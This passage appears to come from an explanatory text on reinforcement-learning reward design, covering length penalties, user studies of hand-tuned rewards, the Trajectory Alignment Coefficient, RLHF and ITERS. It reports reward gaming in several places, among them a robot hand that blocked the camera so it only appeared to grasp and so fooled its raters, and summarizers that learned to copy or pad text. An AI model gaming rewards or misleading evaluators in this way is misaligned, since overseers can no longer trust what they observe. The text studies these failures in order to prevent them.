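| Target 4,000 | adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | none | 75.5% | 19,553 |
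| Target 12,000 | fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| Target 12,000 | adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Target 8,000 | fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 |
| Target 8,000 | adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The smaller model wrote 63% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. With a target of 8,000 tokens, the larger and more accurate model wrote 38% fewer but lost about 5.5 points of accuracy, and the adaptive penalty did only slightly better than the fixed one. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on the easiest set, AMC, and by 8.1 on AIME 2025, so an average over easy questions could easily hide the larger loss on harder ones.

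The adaptive penalty did better at the other two targets, but Li, Ma and colleagues report only one fixed weight for each target, so a better-chosen weight might have done as well. All the trained models exceeded their target length on these tests. The limit applied to the training problems, and harder problems can need longer answers.

A length penalty can also remove the reasoning altogether. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), most answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no longer had a marked thinking section after training with such a penalty. The paper also warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

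Leaving out the length penalty can be just as bad if the rest of the reward favours long answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Rewarding only the outcome shrank its answers to almost nothing. When its designers rewarded its reasoning with rubrics but removed the length penalty, its answers grew without limit, without a matching gain in accuracy.

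Discounting is another way to encourage short answers. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a right answer is worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language-model training sets the factor to 1, so few people have tried this.

A designer who cares more about accuracy than length can constrain accuracy instead. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) makes answers as short as possible while keeping performance above a threshold. The designer chooses the threshold, and training determines the length.

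### Keeping several objectives separate

When a system has many objectives, its designer could keep a separate score for each and combine the scores only when the system chooses an action. Smith and colleagues argue for this approach, called *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They hope that each objective will keep the system from pursuing the others too far. For example, a system that pursues human happiness by sacrificing freedom would score badly on a separate objective for autonomy.

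Their own method counts losses more heavily than gains. Suppose one action scores 10 on speed and −4 on safety, and another scores 2 on each. Adding the scores favours the first action, 6 to 4. If losses count three times as much, the first action scores −2 and the second wins. (Smith and colleagues use a smooth curve on which the cost of a loss grows exponentially.)

A commenter on their essay replied that this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, because some formula still turns the scores into one number. The designer has to decide that losses count three times as much, just as the car's designer has to choose the penalty for a crash. Smith and colleagues agree that the designer must set a relative scale between objectives. They also warn that a system with many objectives and a strong aversion to losses might never act, like the car that stays parked.

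Another option is to rank the objectives, so that the system optimizes for speed only after it has reached a set level of safety. Designers then don't have to decide how much safety a gain in speed is worth, but they still have to choose the order and the level. In a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, Smith and colleagues found that a flexible trade-off led to a solution faster than a strict threshold.

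The same commenter saw two advantages in separate scores. People can inspect the scores, and they can change the formula while the system is running. If safety turns out to matter more than the designer thought, the system can immediately give it more weight. The adjustment is only approximate because the system learned its estimates of future scores while acting on the old formula.

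## Revising a reward by trial and error, and checking it against human rankings

Partial scores, penalties and limits all require the designer to choose numbers, and most designers do so by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox reports the same for all eight driving systems whose designers described their process to him and his co-authors by email.

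The process is slow, and *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) calls the lack of guidance on it and the burden of unstructured tuning a major barrier for researchers who want to simulate people's arm movements. Booth and colleagues examined whether the process produces good rewards, using a task small enough that they could calculate the right answer.

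### Four numbers for a hungry creature

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is a variant of Singh and colleagues' grid, on which a creature cannot eat while thirsty. An attempt now lasts 200 steps, and on each step the creature moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks.

The task metric is the number of "fed" steps, meaning steps on which the creature is not hungry. No policy can score 200, because the creature has to keep walking back to the water. Muslimani and colleagues calculated that the best policy averages about 96 fed steps in one layout of a 4 by 4 grid.

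The designer chooses four numbers, one for each condition the creature can be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Fed | c | d |

A reward then has the form (a, b, c, d). The sparse reward, (0, 0, 1, 1), copies the task metric.

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train as many creatures as they liked. They spoke aloud while they worked. They then submitted their best combination, and anyone whose creature finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

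Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, so nobody needed to add anything to it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each.

On a grid this small, a computer can calculate the best policy for a reward directly, which avoids the randomness of training. Booth and colleagues did this for every submitted reward, using the discount factor the participant had chosen. They called a reward valid in a layout if its best policy kept the creature fed for as many steps as the best policy under the sparse reward. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 by 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a smaller one.

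| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The remaining 53% submitted a reward whose best policy does the wrong thing when the food and water are far apart, so more training or a better algorithm would not have helped them. Participants also chose the discount factor, so some of the failures may come from that rather than from the four numbers.

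### The creature that only drinks

One participant, P25, submitted (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1) and explained the choice while making it. P25 gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, the worst. Not being thirsty seemed better to P25 than not being hungry, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35.

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. To see why, suppose there is no discounting and the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. The creature has just drunk and sets off for a meal. Once it starts eating, it can expect about ten steps before it becomes thirsty again.

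| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 · 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating, and thirsty on the last step | 10 | 9 · 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 · (−1) = −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 2.35 |

The trip to eat earns about 0.08 per step. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry, but it is thirsty on no more than about one step in ten, so it earns at least 0.9 · 0.3 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.17 per step, about twice as much.

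That trip was lucky, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The rest of the time, the creature has to turn back before eating anything, losing 1 per step.

Every extra step between the food and the water adds 0.3 on the way out and subtracts 1 on the way back, so a reward that works when they are close together can fail when they are far apart. P23 submitted such a reward, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The best policy under it does the task when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, the best policy leaves the creature hungry, though not thirsty.

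P25 could still have punished hunger by choosing (−1, −1, 1, 1). This is twice the sparse reward, minus 1, and subtracting a constant is safe here because every attempt lasts exactly 200 steps.

### Rating states and forgetting the sum

Booth and colleagues read the transcripts to find out how people chose their numbers. Like P25, 83% of participants at least once ranked the four conditions by how good each was and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the creature would be in each condition. Booth and colleagues name this way of choosing numbers as the main cause of the invalid rewards.

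P25's mistake is easy to make because being only hungry is obviously better than being both hungry and thirsty. But a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole attempt, so a small positive reward for a condition the creature can remain in keeps accumulating. P25's reward therefore encourages the creature to stay hungry but not thirsty, when it should pass through that condition on the way to the food. The bicycle that rode in circles had also found a reward it could collect repeatedly.

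Understanding this problem does not seem to be enough to avoid it. P23 warned that if being hungry but not thirsty earned a positive reward, the creature "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 still submitted a reward that gives 0.5 for that condition.

About half of the participants pointed to a specific fault in the creature's behaviour, or in the reward, at least once before they changed a number. P5, for example, noticed that a large penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was discouraging the creature because it would incur that penalty on its way back to the water. But participants also relied on things they had heard, intuition and guesses. P28 reasoned about three of the four conditions and then said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

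Like experts, people without any training ignore how rewards accumulate when they reward a learner by hand, as Knox and Stone found in earlier work that Booth and colleagues cite.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error has another problem, which would remain even if every reward were valid. The designer tests each candidate with a particular learning algorithm and particular settings, and keeps whichever works best. The winner may owe its success to that combination. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that has learned the quirks of its training examples. Reward R₁ is overfitted to a set-up if another reward R₂ exists such that:

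in that set-up: average task score with R₁ > average task score with R₂

across many set-ups: average task score with R₁ < average task score with R₂

To see how much the set-up matters, they generated 5,196 rewards by choosing each number from nine possible values, leaving out some rewards that plainly fail. They trained Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, ten times on each reward. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the creature spent fed over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

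Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of rewards that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A correction deals with ties. A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they agree on half the pairs, as unrelated rankings would.

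| Setting changed | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the learner's estimates. When one of these rewards did better than another at one learning rate, it also did better at a different learning rate only slightly more than half the time.

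The discount factor results are not that surprising, because changing the factor so much changes the problem, and a designer would expect different rewards to do well. Knox suggests working out how many steps it takes for a reward to fall to a tenth of its value. It takes 229 steps with a factor of 0.99, about ten with 0.8, and between three and four with 0.5. On the 6 by 6 grid the food is at least five steps from the water, so a learner leaving the water with a factor of 0.5 gives a meal very little weight. The learning rate doesn't change which policy is best, so its tau of 0.11 is stronger evidence of overfitting.

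Chance also lowers these figures, because ten runs give only a rough average for each reward. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated some extreme cases. In 1,000 further runs at each discount factor, the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) kept the creature fed for an average of about 47 steps per attempt at a factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99, a difference that is not due to chance.

They then compared four algorithms, including three that use neural networks. These take longer to train, so they used 107 rewards written by the participants, all valid in the easy layouts. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. With the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), the creature stayed fed for 46 steps per attempt under an algorithm called DDQN and for practically none under another called A2C. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 30 new runs, the figures were about 28 and 3. The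 gap is still large, but the drop shows how much luck can contribute to a result chosen for being extreme.

For two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of all 107 rewards was (0, 0, 1, 1), the sparse reward that almost every participant had abandoned.

### Did the participants overfit?

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted, counting only those who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. The researchers trained creatures on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms, and looked for an earlier reward that clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. For example, an early reward tried by P20, (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), scored 138,092 fed steps over 5,000 attempts with DDQN, but the reward P20 later submitted, (−5, 15, 5, 100), scored 1,031.

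This test is looser than the definition. "Clearly beat" meant a lead of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 attempts, or only four steps per attempt, and a lead with just one of three algorithms was enough. The researchers also set aside the algorithm and settings that the participant had used, so we can't tell from the test whether the submitted reward suited that algorithm and those settings or was simply a poor choice after an hour of noisy experiments. The safer conclusion is that 15 of the 22 had already tried a reward that was better for at least one common algorithm, and did not submit it.

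Tuning a reward by trial and error can make algorithms harder to compare. Suppose a researcher adds a component to an algorithm, tunes the reward until the algorithm works well, and then removes the component to see what it contributed. If performance falls, the component may have been useful, or the reward may just have been tuned to work with it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that each researcher may tune.

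The study was limited to one small task whose metric everyone knew, while in many real projects the metric is hard to write down. All but one of the 30 experts were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they had an hour. The four-number format also ruled out potential-based shaping, the safe kind, because it depends on two successive states and these rewards depended on only one. Participants who wanted to help the learner therefore had no guaranteed way to do it. People with more time and freedom might do better, but they would usually have far more than four numbers to choose.

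### Checking a reward without training

Most of the work in trial and error is training a policy on every candidate reward. But the designer can discover that P25's reward is wrong without training a policy, by writing down two attempts and adding up the rewards for each. In one, the creature makes seven of the lucky trips described above, and in the other it drinks for 200 steps. The trips return about 16 and the drinking about 34, but anyone who wants a fed creature would rank the trips higher.

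Knox calls looking for such mismatches the most powerful method he knows for finding faults in a reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, turns it into a score. A person who knows the task compares pairs of recorded attempts and says which is better. The designer calculates the return of each attempt under the candidate reward and checks whether the higher return goes to the one the person preferred. The score is Kendall's tau again, now comparing a reward with a person:

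coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀) · (P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that only the person considers equally good. If four pairs agree, one disagrees and there are no ties, the coefficient is (4 − 1)/√(5 · 5) = 0.6. Adding a sixth pair, in which the person prefers one attempt but the reward gives both the same return, lowers the coefficient to 3/√(6 · 5), or about 0.55.

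The score counts all disagreements equally, so it can hide a serious one. In the earlier driving example, the four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and a 10% risk of a crash) form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches a sensible person's on five of them, for a coefficient of 0.67, but it places the 10% risk above staying parked. A designer should therefore check which pairs the rankings disagree on, as well as how many.

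Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a potential-based reward leaves the coefficient unchanged if the attempts in each pair start from the same situation (or the same mix of situations) and never end. The telescoping sum then changes both returns by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient either. Rewards that differ only in these ways make the same behavior optimal, and they get the same score.

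The person doesn't have to rank many attempts, at least in a small task. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 Hungry Thirsty rewards on a set of 1,200 attempts and again on smaller sets. Scores from 12 attempts had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, and scores from 25 attempts had one of 0.93. The attempts should differ widely, because if the creature never stands at the water in any of them, the check can't detect a reward for standing there. The researchers used partly trained policies and picked four attempts each from poor, middling and good ones.

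### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on the Hungry Thirsty task with 11 practitioners. In each round, participants saw two finished rewards and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. They could always see the ranking and watch the clips. Everyone did four rounds with no further help, four with the coefficient, and four with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

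| Help given | Better reward chosen | Workload | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The workload scale runs from 1 to 7, and the "better" reward is the one that produced better policies across three algorithms and many settings. The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the time savings were not. The times also leave out the work of ranking the attempts.

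The study tested the coefficient under favorable conditions. Instead of asking a real expert to rank the attempts, the researchers ranked them by the task metric, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. A real expert's rankings would be less consistent.

In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward also led to far better policies, which kept the creature fed for roughly 30 to 52 steps, compared with fewer than two for the other reward's policies. In all 11, only the worse reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, so anyone who knew about P25's mistake could have chosen correctly without the coefficient. But without help, these practitioners chose correctly only 65% of the time (guessing would have given 50%), so the coefficient at least pointed them to a fault they often missed.

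### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of choosing the reward weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight weights, which cover changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing, and landing safely.

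Eleven practitioners, each with a master's degree or a doctorate, took part in new individual sessions. One of the researchers played the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw the returns of both attempts in each pair, so they could check whether the preferred one scored higher. The other six also saw the coefficient. Both displays updated as soon as a participant changed a weight. The researchers trained policies only after each session ended.

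The researchers then trained policies on each final reward and measured how often the craft touched the landing pad with at least one leg. The average was 0.63 for participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for those who didn't. Participants who saw it also reported a workload about 30% lower. They still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't see it. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study, who trained a policy to test each idea, tried about four rewards in an hour.

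The averages hide very uneven results. Here are all 11 participants, in order of their final coefficient:

| Final coefficient | Saw it while tuning | Successful landings | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | no | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | 54 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | 21 |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | no | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | 55 |
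| 0.75 | yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.81 | yes | 99% | 89 |

A low coefficient predicted failure well. All three rewards with a coefficient below 0.5 failed completely, and their weights contain obvious mistakes. Two reward the craft for moving away from the pad, probably because the participants mixed up the sign, and the third gives 20 points for crashing. A coefficient above 0.6 was much less informative. Of the eight rewards in that range, four led to nearly perfect landing, two to some successful landings and two to none.

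The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 shows one reason for this. It is sparse, giving 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranks attempts much as the expert does, but a policy trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. The coefficient measures whether a reward favors the right behavior, not whether a learner can discover that behavior, so a designer still has to train a policy to check.

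### How much 11 people can show

The difference between 0.63 and 0.20 comes from very few people. Only one of the five participants without the coefficient succeeded at all. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. If the participant whose craft landed 60% of the time had failed instead, it would have doubled from about 0.04 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

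The test was also one-sided, so it checked only whether seeing the coefficient made people do better, not whether it made them do worse. This is defensible when nobody would expect harm, but it halves the p-value. A two-sided test on the same results would give about 0.08.

A one-sided test causes a different problem in the comparison of experience. Participants who saw the coefficient rated their experience with reward design at 5.8 out of 7 on average, and the others rated theirs at 5.0. Muslimani, Du and colleagues report a p-value of 0.79 and conclude that experience is unlikely to explain the results. But because the first group's average is higher, a p-value that high comes from testing whether that group was *less* experienced. Testing whether it was more experienced would give about 0.21. That is not significant either, but with 11 people the test could easily miss a real difference.

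The first study is stronger in one respect, because every participant worked both with and without the coefficient and so served as their own comparison. Together, the two studies make it likely that the coefficient helps people notice a badly wrong reward, but they give only weak evidence that it helps people write a good one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues considered 44 revisions too many, and then used a method they call Soft-TAC to fit the weights to the expert's choices by computer.

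### A procedure for revising

Knox says that the field has no established best practices for designing rewards yet. The mistakes in these studies do suggest a sensible order of work:

1. Train on the task metric first, if it can serve as a reward. Almost everyone in Hungry Thirsty skipped this step, and the sparse reward would have worked.
2. If the learner needs help, put the added terms in a separate function, as Knox recommends, and plot the return with and without them. If only the return with the added terms is rising, the learner is collecting the help and not doing the task.
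3. Before training on a new reward, add up its return for several attempts that a person has ranked. Include the laziest behaviours available, such as standing still, drinking for ever or crashing at once. If one of them outscores an honest attempt, fix the reward first.
4. Change one thing at a time. Participants in Hungry Thirsty could change the reward, the algorithm and its settings together, and anyone who does so can't tell which change made the difference.
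5. Write down the reason for each change and what it should do to the behaviour. "The creature stays at the water because b is positive, so I am setting b to 0" is a claim that the next run can prove wrong. An arbitrary small value can't be wrong in that way, so the designer learns little from it.
6. Test in the hardest layouts, with the food and water as far apart as they can be. Eleven of the 30 participants had a reward that was valid in adjacent corners and failed in opposite ones.
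7. Before settling on a reward, go back through the record and retrain the two or three best candidates with several random starts and at least one other algorithm. P20 had written a far better reward for DDQN than the one they handed in, and a rerun of the earlier candidates would have revealed it.

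## Learning what people want from comparisons, corrections and questions

Some goals are hard to write as a reward even though most people would recognise success. Most people can tell which of two simulated robots did the better backflip, but few could define a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds. The designer can instead collect people's judgements and have a computer find a reward that fits those judgements.

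### From choices to a reward

A person watches clips of two attempts, A and B, and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives every step in the clips a number, and these add up to a predicted return for each clip. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns the two returns into the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(return of A) / (exp(return of A) + exp(return of B))

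If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, this is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. The training loss measures how badly the prediction fits the choice the person actually made:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the person's choice)

The loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons, which raises the predicted return of clips that people prefer. When the person calls two clips equally good, each choice counts for half, and the loss is smallest when the two predicted returns are equal.

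Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 88%. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a typical step should earn 0 or 100. This doesn't matter if every attempt lasts equally long, but otherwise a reward per step that is too high or too low can cause the same problems as a badly chosen time penalty.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this approach work with neural networks on complex tasks. The policy trained on the current reward model while a person compared one- to two-second clips of the policy's attempts and a program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

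Researchers used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. They made the comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

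To measure how well the method worked, the researchers also tested it on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game, Qbert, the learner never got past the first level. Contractors needed only three to five seconds for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

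People have to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the learner in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

Developers later applied the method to language models, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the main way developers fine-tune language models before release.

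### When people choose inconsistently

On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of artificial comparisons computed from the real score. Often they did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that errors, disagreements between contractors and their uneven pace of work may explain the gap.

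Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a single mistaken choice can add a lot to the loss. If the predicted returns of two clips differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one by mistake, the loss is 10, as much as the total from nearly 80 correct choices at a difference of 2. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice then never falls below 5%, and the loss from one comparison never exceeds 3.

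Soft-TAC, the method that Muslimani, Du and colleagues developed after watching people tune rewards by hand, limits the loss in a different way. It replaces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which counts agreements and disagreements, with a smooth approximation that a computer can optimise:

loss = 1 − average of tanh(α · (return of preferred attempt − return of other attempt))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α (alpha) sets how steeply. The table compares the losses for a single choice, with α set to 1:

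| Preferred attempt's return minus the other's | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
| −20 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

In the last two rows, the Soft-TAC loss has stopped changing, so training doesn't adjust the reward model to fit that choice. This is useful if the person made a mistake, but it also means that training may not fix a reward model that gets a correct choice badly wrong. Muslimani, Du and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, mistakes don't change which reward is best, provided that people choose correctly more than half the time on every pair and some available reward fits all the correct choices.

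In their experiments, they learned a reward with each loss and then trained new policies on it:

| Task | Measure | Bradley–Terry | Soft-TAC | Task's standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | return | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | return | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (racing game) | fastest lap | 277.7 s | 270.7 s | 276.0 s |

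The difference between the two losses was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo. There, the preferences came from lap times, not from people, and the computer had to learn only one weight, the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0. The Bradley–Terry loss stopped at 0.5 because comparisons that the model could not fit pulled the weight down as hard as the others pulled it up. The experiment used the plain Bradley–Terry loss as its baseline, so it doesn't show whether assuming that 10% of answers are random would have helped as much.

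In Lunar Lander, the computer did about as well as the practitioners who could see the coefficient while tuning the weights (63%) and significantly better than those who could not (20%). It had the advantage of learning from about ten times as many of the expert's comparisons as the practitioners saw. Still, once someone has made the comparisons, there seems to be little reason to adjust eight weights by hand.

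### What people can see and what they like

A reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what the designer wants. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters approved because they could not judge depth from the video. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people estimate depth.

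Training models to summarize text has led to similar problems. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters were told only to check that summaries were accurate. They preferred sentences copied from the original, so the model learned to copy. The raters in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest summaries allowed. More comparisons from the same raters would only have taught the models these preferences more accurately. To fix this, the designer has to change what the raters see or are asked to judge.

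The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people choose by adding up the rewards within each clip, but people also consider what will happen after a clip ends. Suppose one clip from the Hungry Thirsty task shows a hungry creature walking towards food, and another shows it walking away. The creature isn't fed in either clip, so both score zero on the task metric. Most people would still prefer the first, because it leads to a meal. The reward model can fit that choice only by assigning a reward to walking towards food.

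This can speed up learning, as other partial credit can. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people favoured any progress towards passing other cars, and the learner did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. But a creature rewarded for walking towards food may also pace to and fro to collect the reward, which is the same problem as with the bicycle.

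### A learned reward and a new policy

A learned reward can be bad even when the policy trained alongside the reward model does well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. They call it a *relearning failure* when the new policy does badly.

They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on its reward model ran worse. A policy that trains longer between rounds soon produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain few examples of bad running. The researchers think the reward model then gives poor guidance to a new policy, which runs badly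 at first.

A second experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little information about the outer one and sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new policies sought those rewards and received almost no reward on the real task. Averaging five reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, solved the problem in this environment because the models rarely made the same error.

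Both experiments used simple tasks and artificial preferences, so they show that relearning failures can happen, not how common they are. A designer who only needs the policy, and will use it in the environment where it was trained, can keep it and discard the reward model. But anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot should first train a new policy on it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues did this in all their experiments, so their scores are a stricter test of the learned rewards than the original policy's performance would have been.

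### Rating each action as it happens

A person can also watch the learner and rate each action as good or bad straight away. Knox and Stone found that people who give such ratings judge what the learner has just done and ignore how the ratings add up. The ratings may therefore not suit a learner that treats them as ordinary rewards and maximises their sum.

Suppose the person gives the robot on the straight track 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away. These ratings make sense for single actions, but they are the same numbers as the bonus that made the robot rock back and forth forever, so they can cause the same problem. With a discount factor of 0, the learner ignores later ratings and picks the action with the highest expected rating now, so it steps towards the goal every time and arrives.

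A learner with a discount factor of 0 doesn't plan, so the person training it has to know the right action in every situation. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, point out that this is often unrealistic. It is hard to say whether a car should have gone slightly faster at one moment, but easy to see that it has been speeding up dangerously for several seconds.

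Live rating also takes too long if a person must be present throughout training. Christiano and colleagues note that some tasks need thousands of hours of experience. A person can rate a small part of that experience, and a reward model can predict the ratings for the rest.

### Marking a mistake and giving the reason

Gajcin and colleagues' own method, ITERS, starts from a reward that the designer has already written and that may be wrong. It repeats these steps:

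1. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps, such as 20,000.
2. Show the person the ten attempts that score highest under the current reward. If the policy is gaming the reward, it should be visible here.
3. Let the person mark the start and end of any stretch of bad behaviour and give a reason. The reason can be a feature of the situation (such as the car's speed), the actions taken, or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
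4. Make 10,000 artificial copies of each marked stretch. The copies keep whatever the reason mentions and randomise everything else.
5. Train a neural network to predict how many times the person has marked behaviour like this.
6. Subtract λ times that prediction from the original reward, and go back to the first step.

Giving a reason saves the person a great deal of work. If someone marks a car down for changing lanes too often, the learner can't tell from one example whether the problem was the lane changes, the speed or the traffic. The copies vary the speed and the traffic, so the network learns that only the lane changes matter. But a wrong or incomplete reason also produces 10,000 copies, which would teach the network to penalise harmless behaviour.

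Gajcin and colleagues tried the method on three tasks whose rewards each lacked something:

| Task | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | a cost for turning | four turns in a row | 3 |
| Driving on a motorway | a cost for changing lanes | more than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Keeping a shop in stock | a cost for deliveries | more than five orders in a week | 4.3 |

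On the grid, the original reward gave 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step forward but did not penalize turning, so the robot turned on the spot forever. After 50 rounds of training, with an average of three marks in total, it reached the goal as well as a robot trained on the correct reward. On the other two tasks, the policies also came to match those trained on the correct reward. Driving needed far more marks because a car can change lanes too often in many ways.

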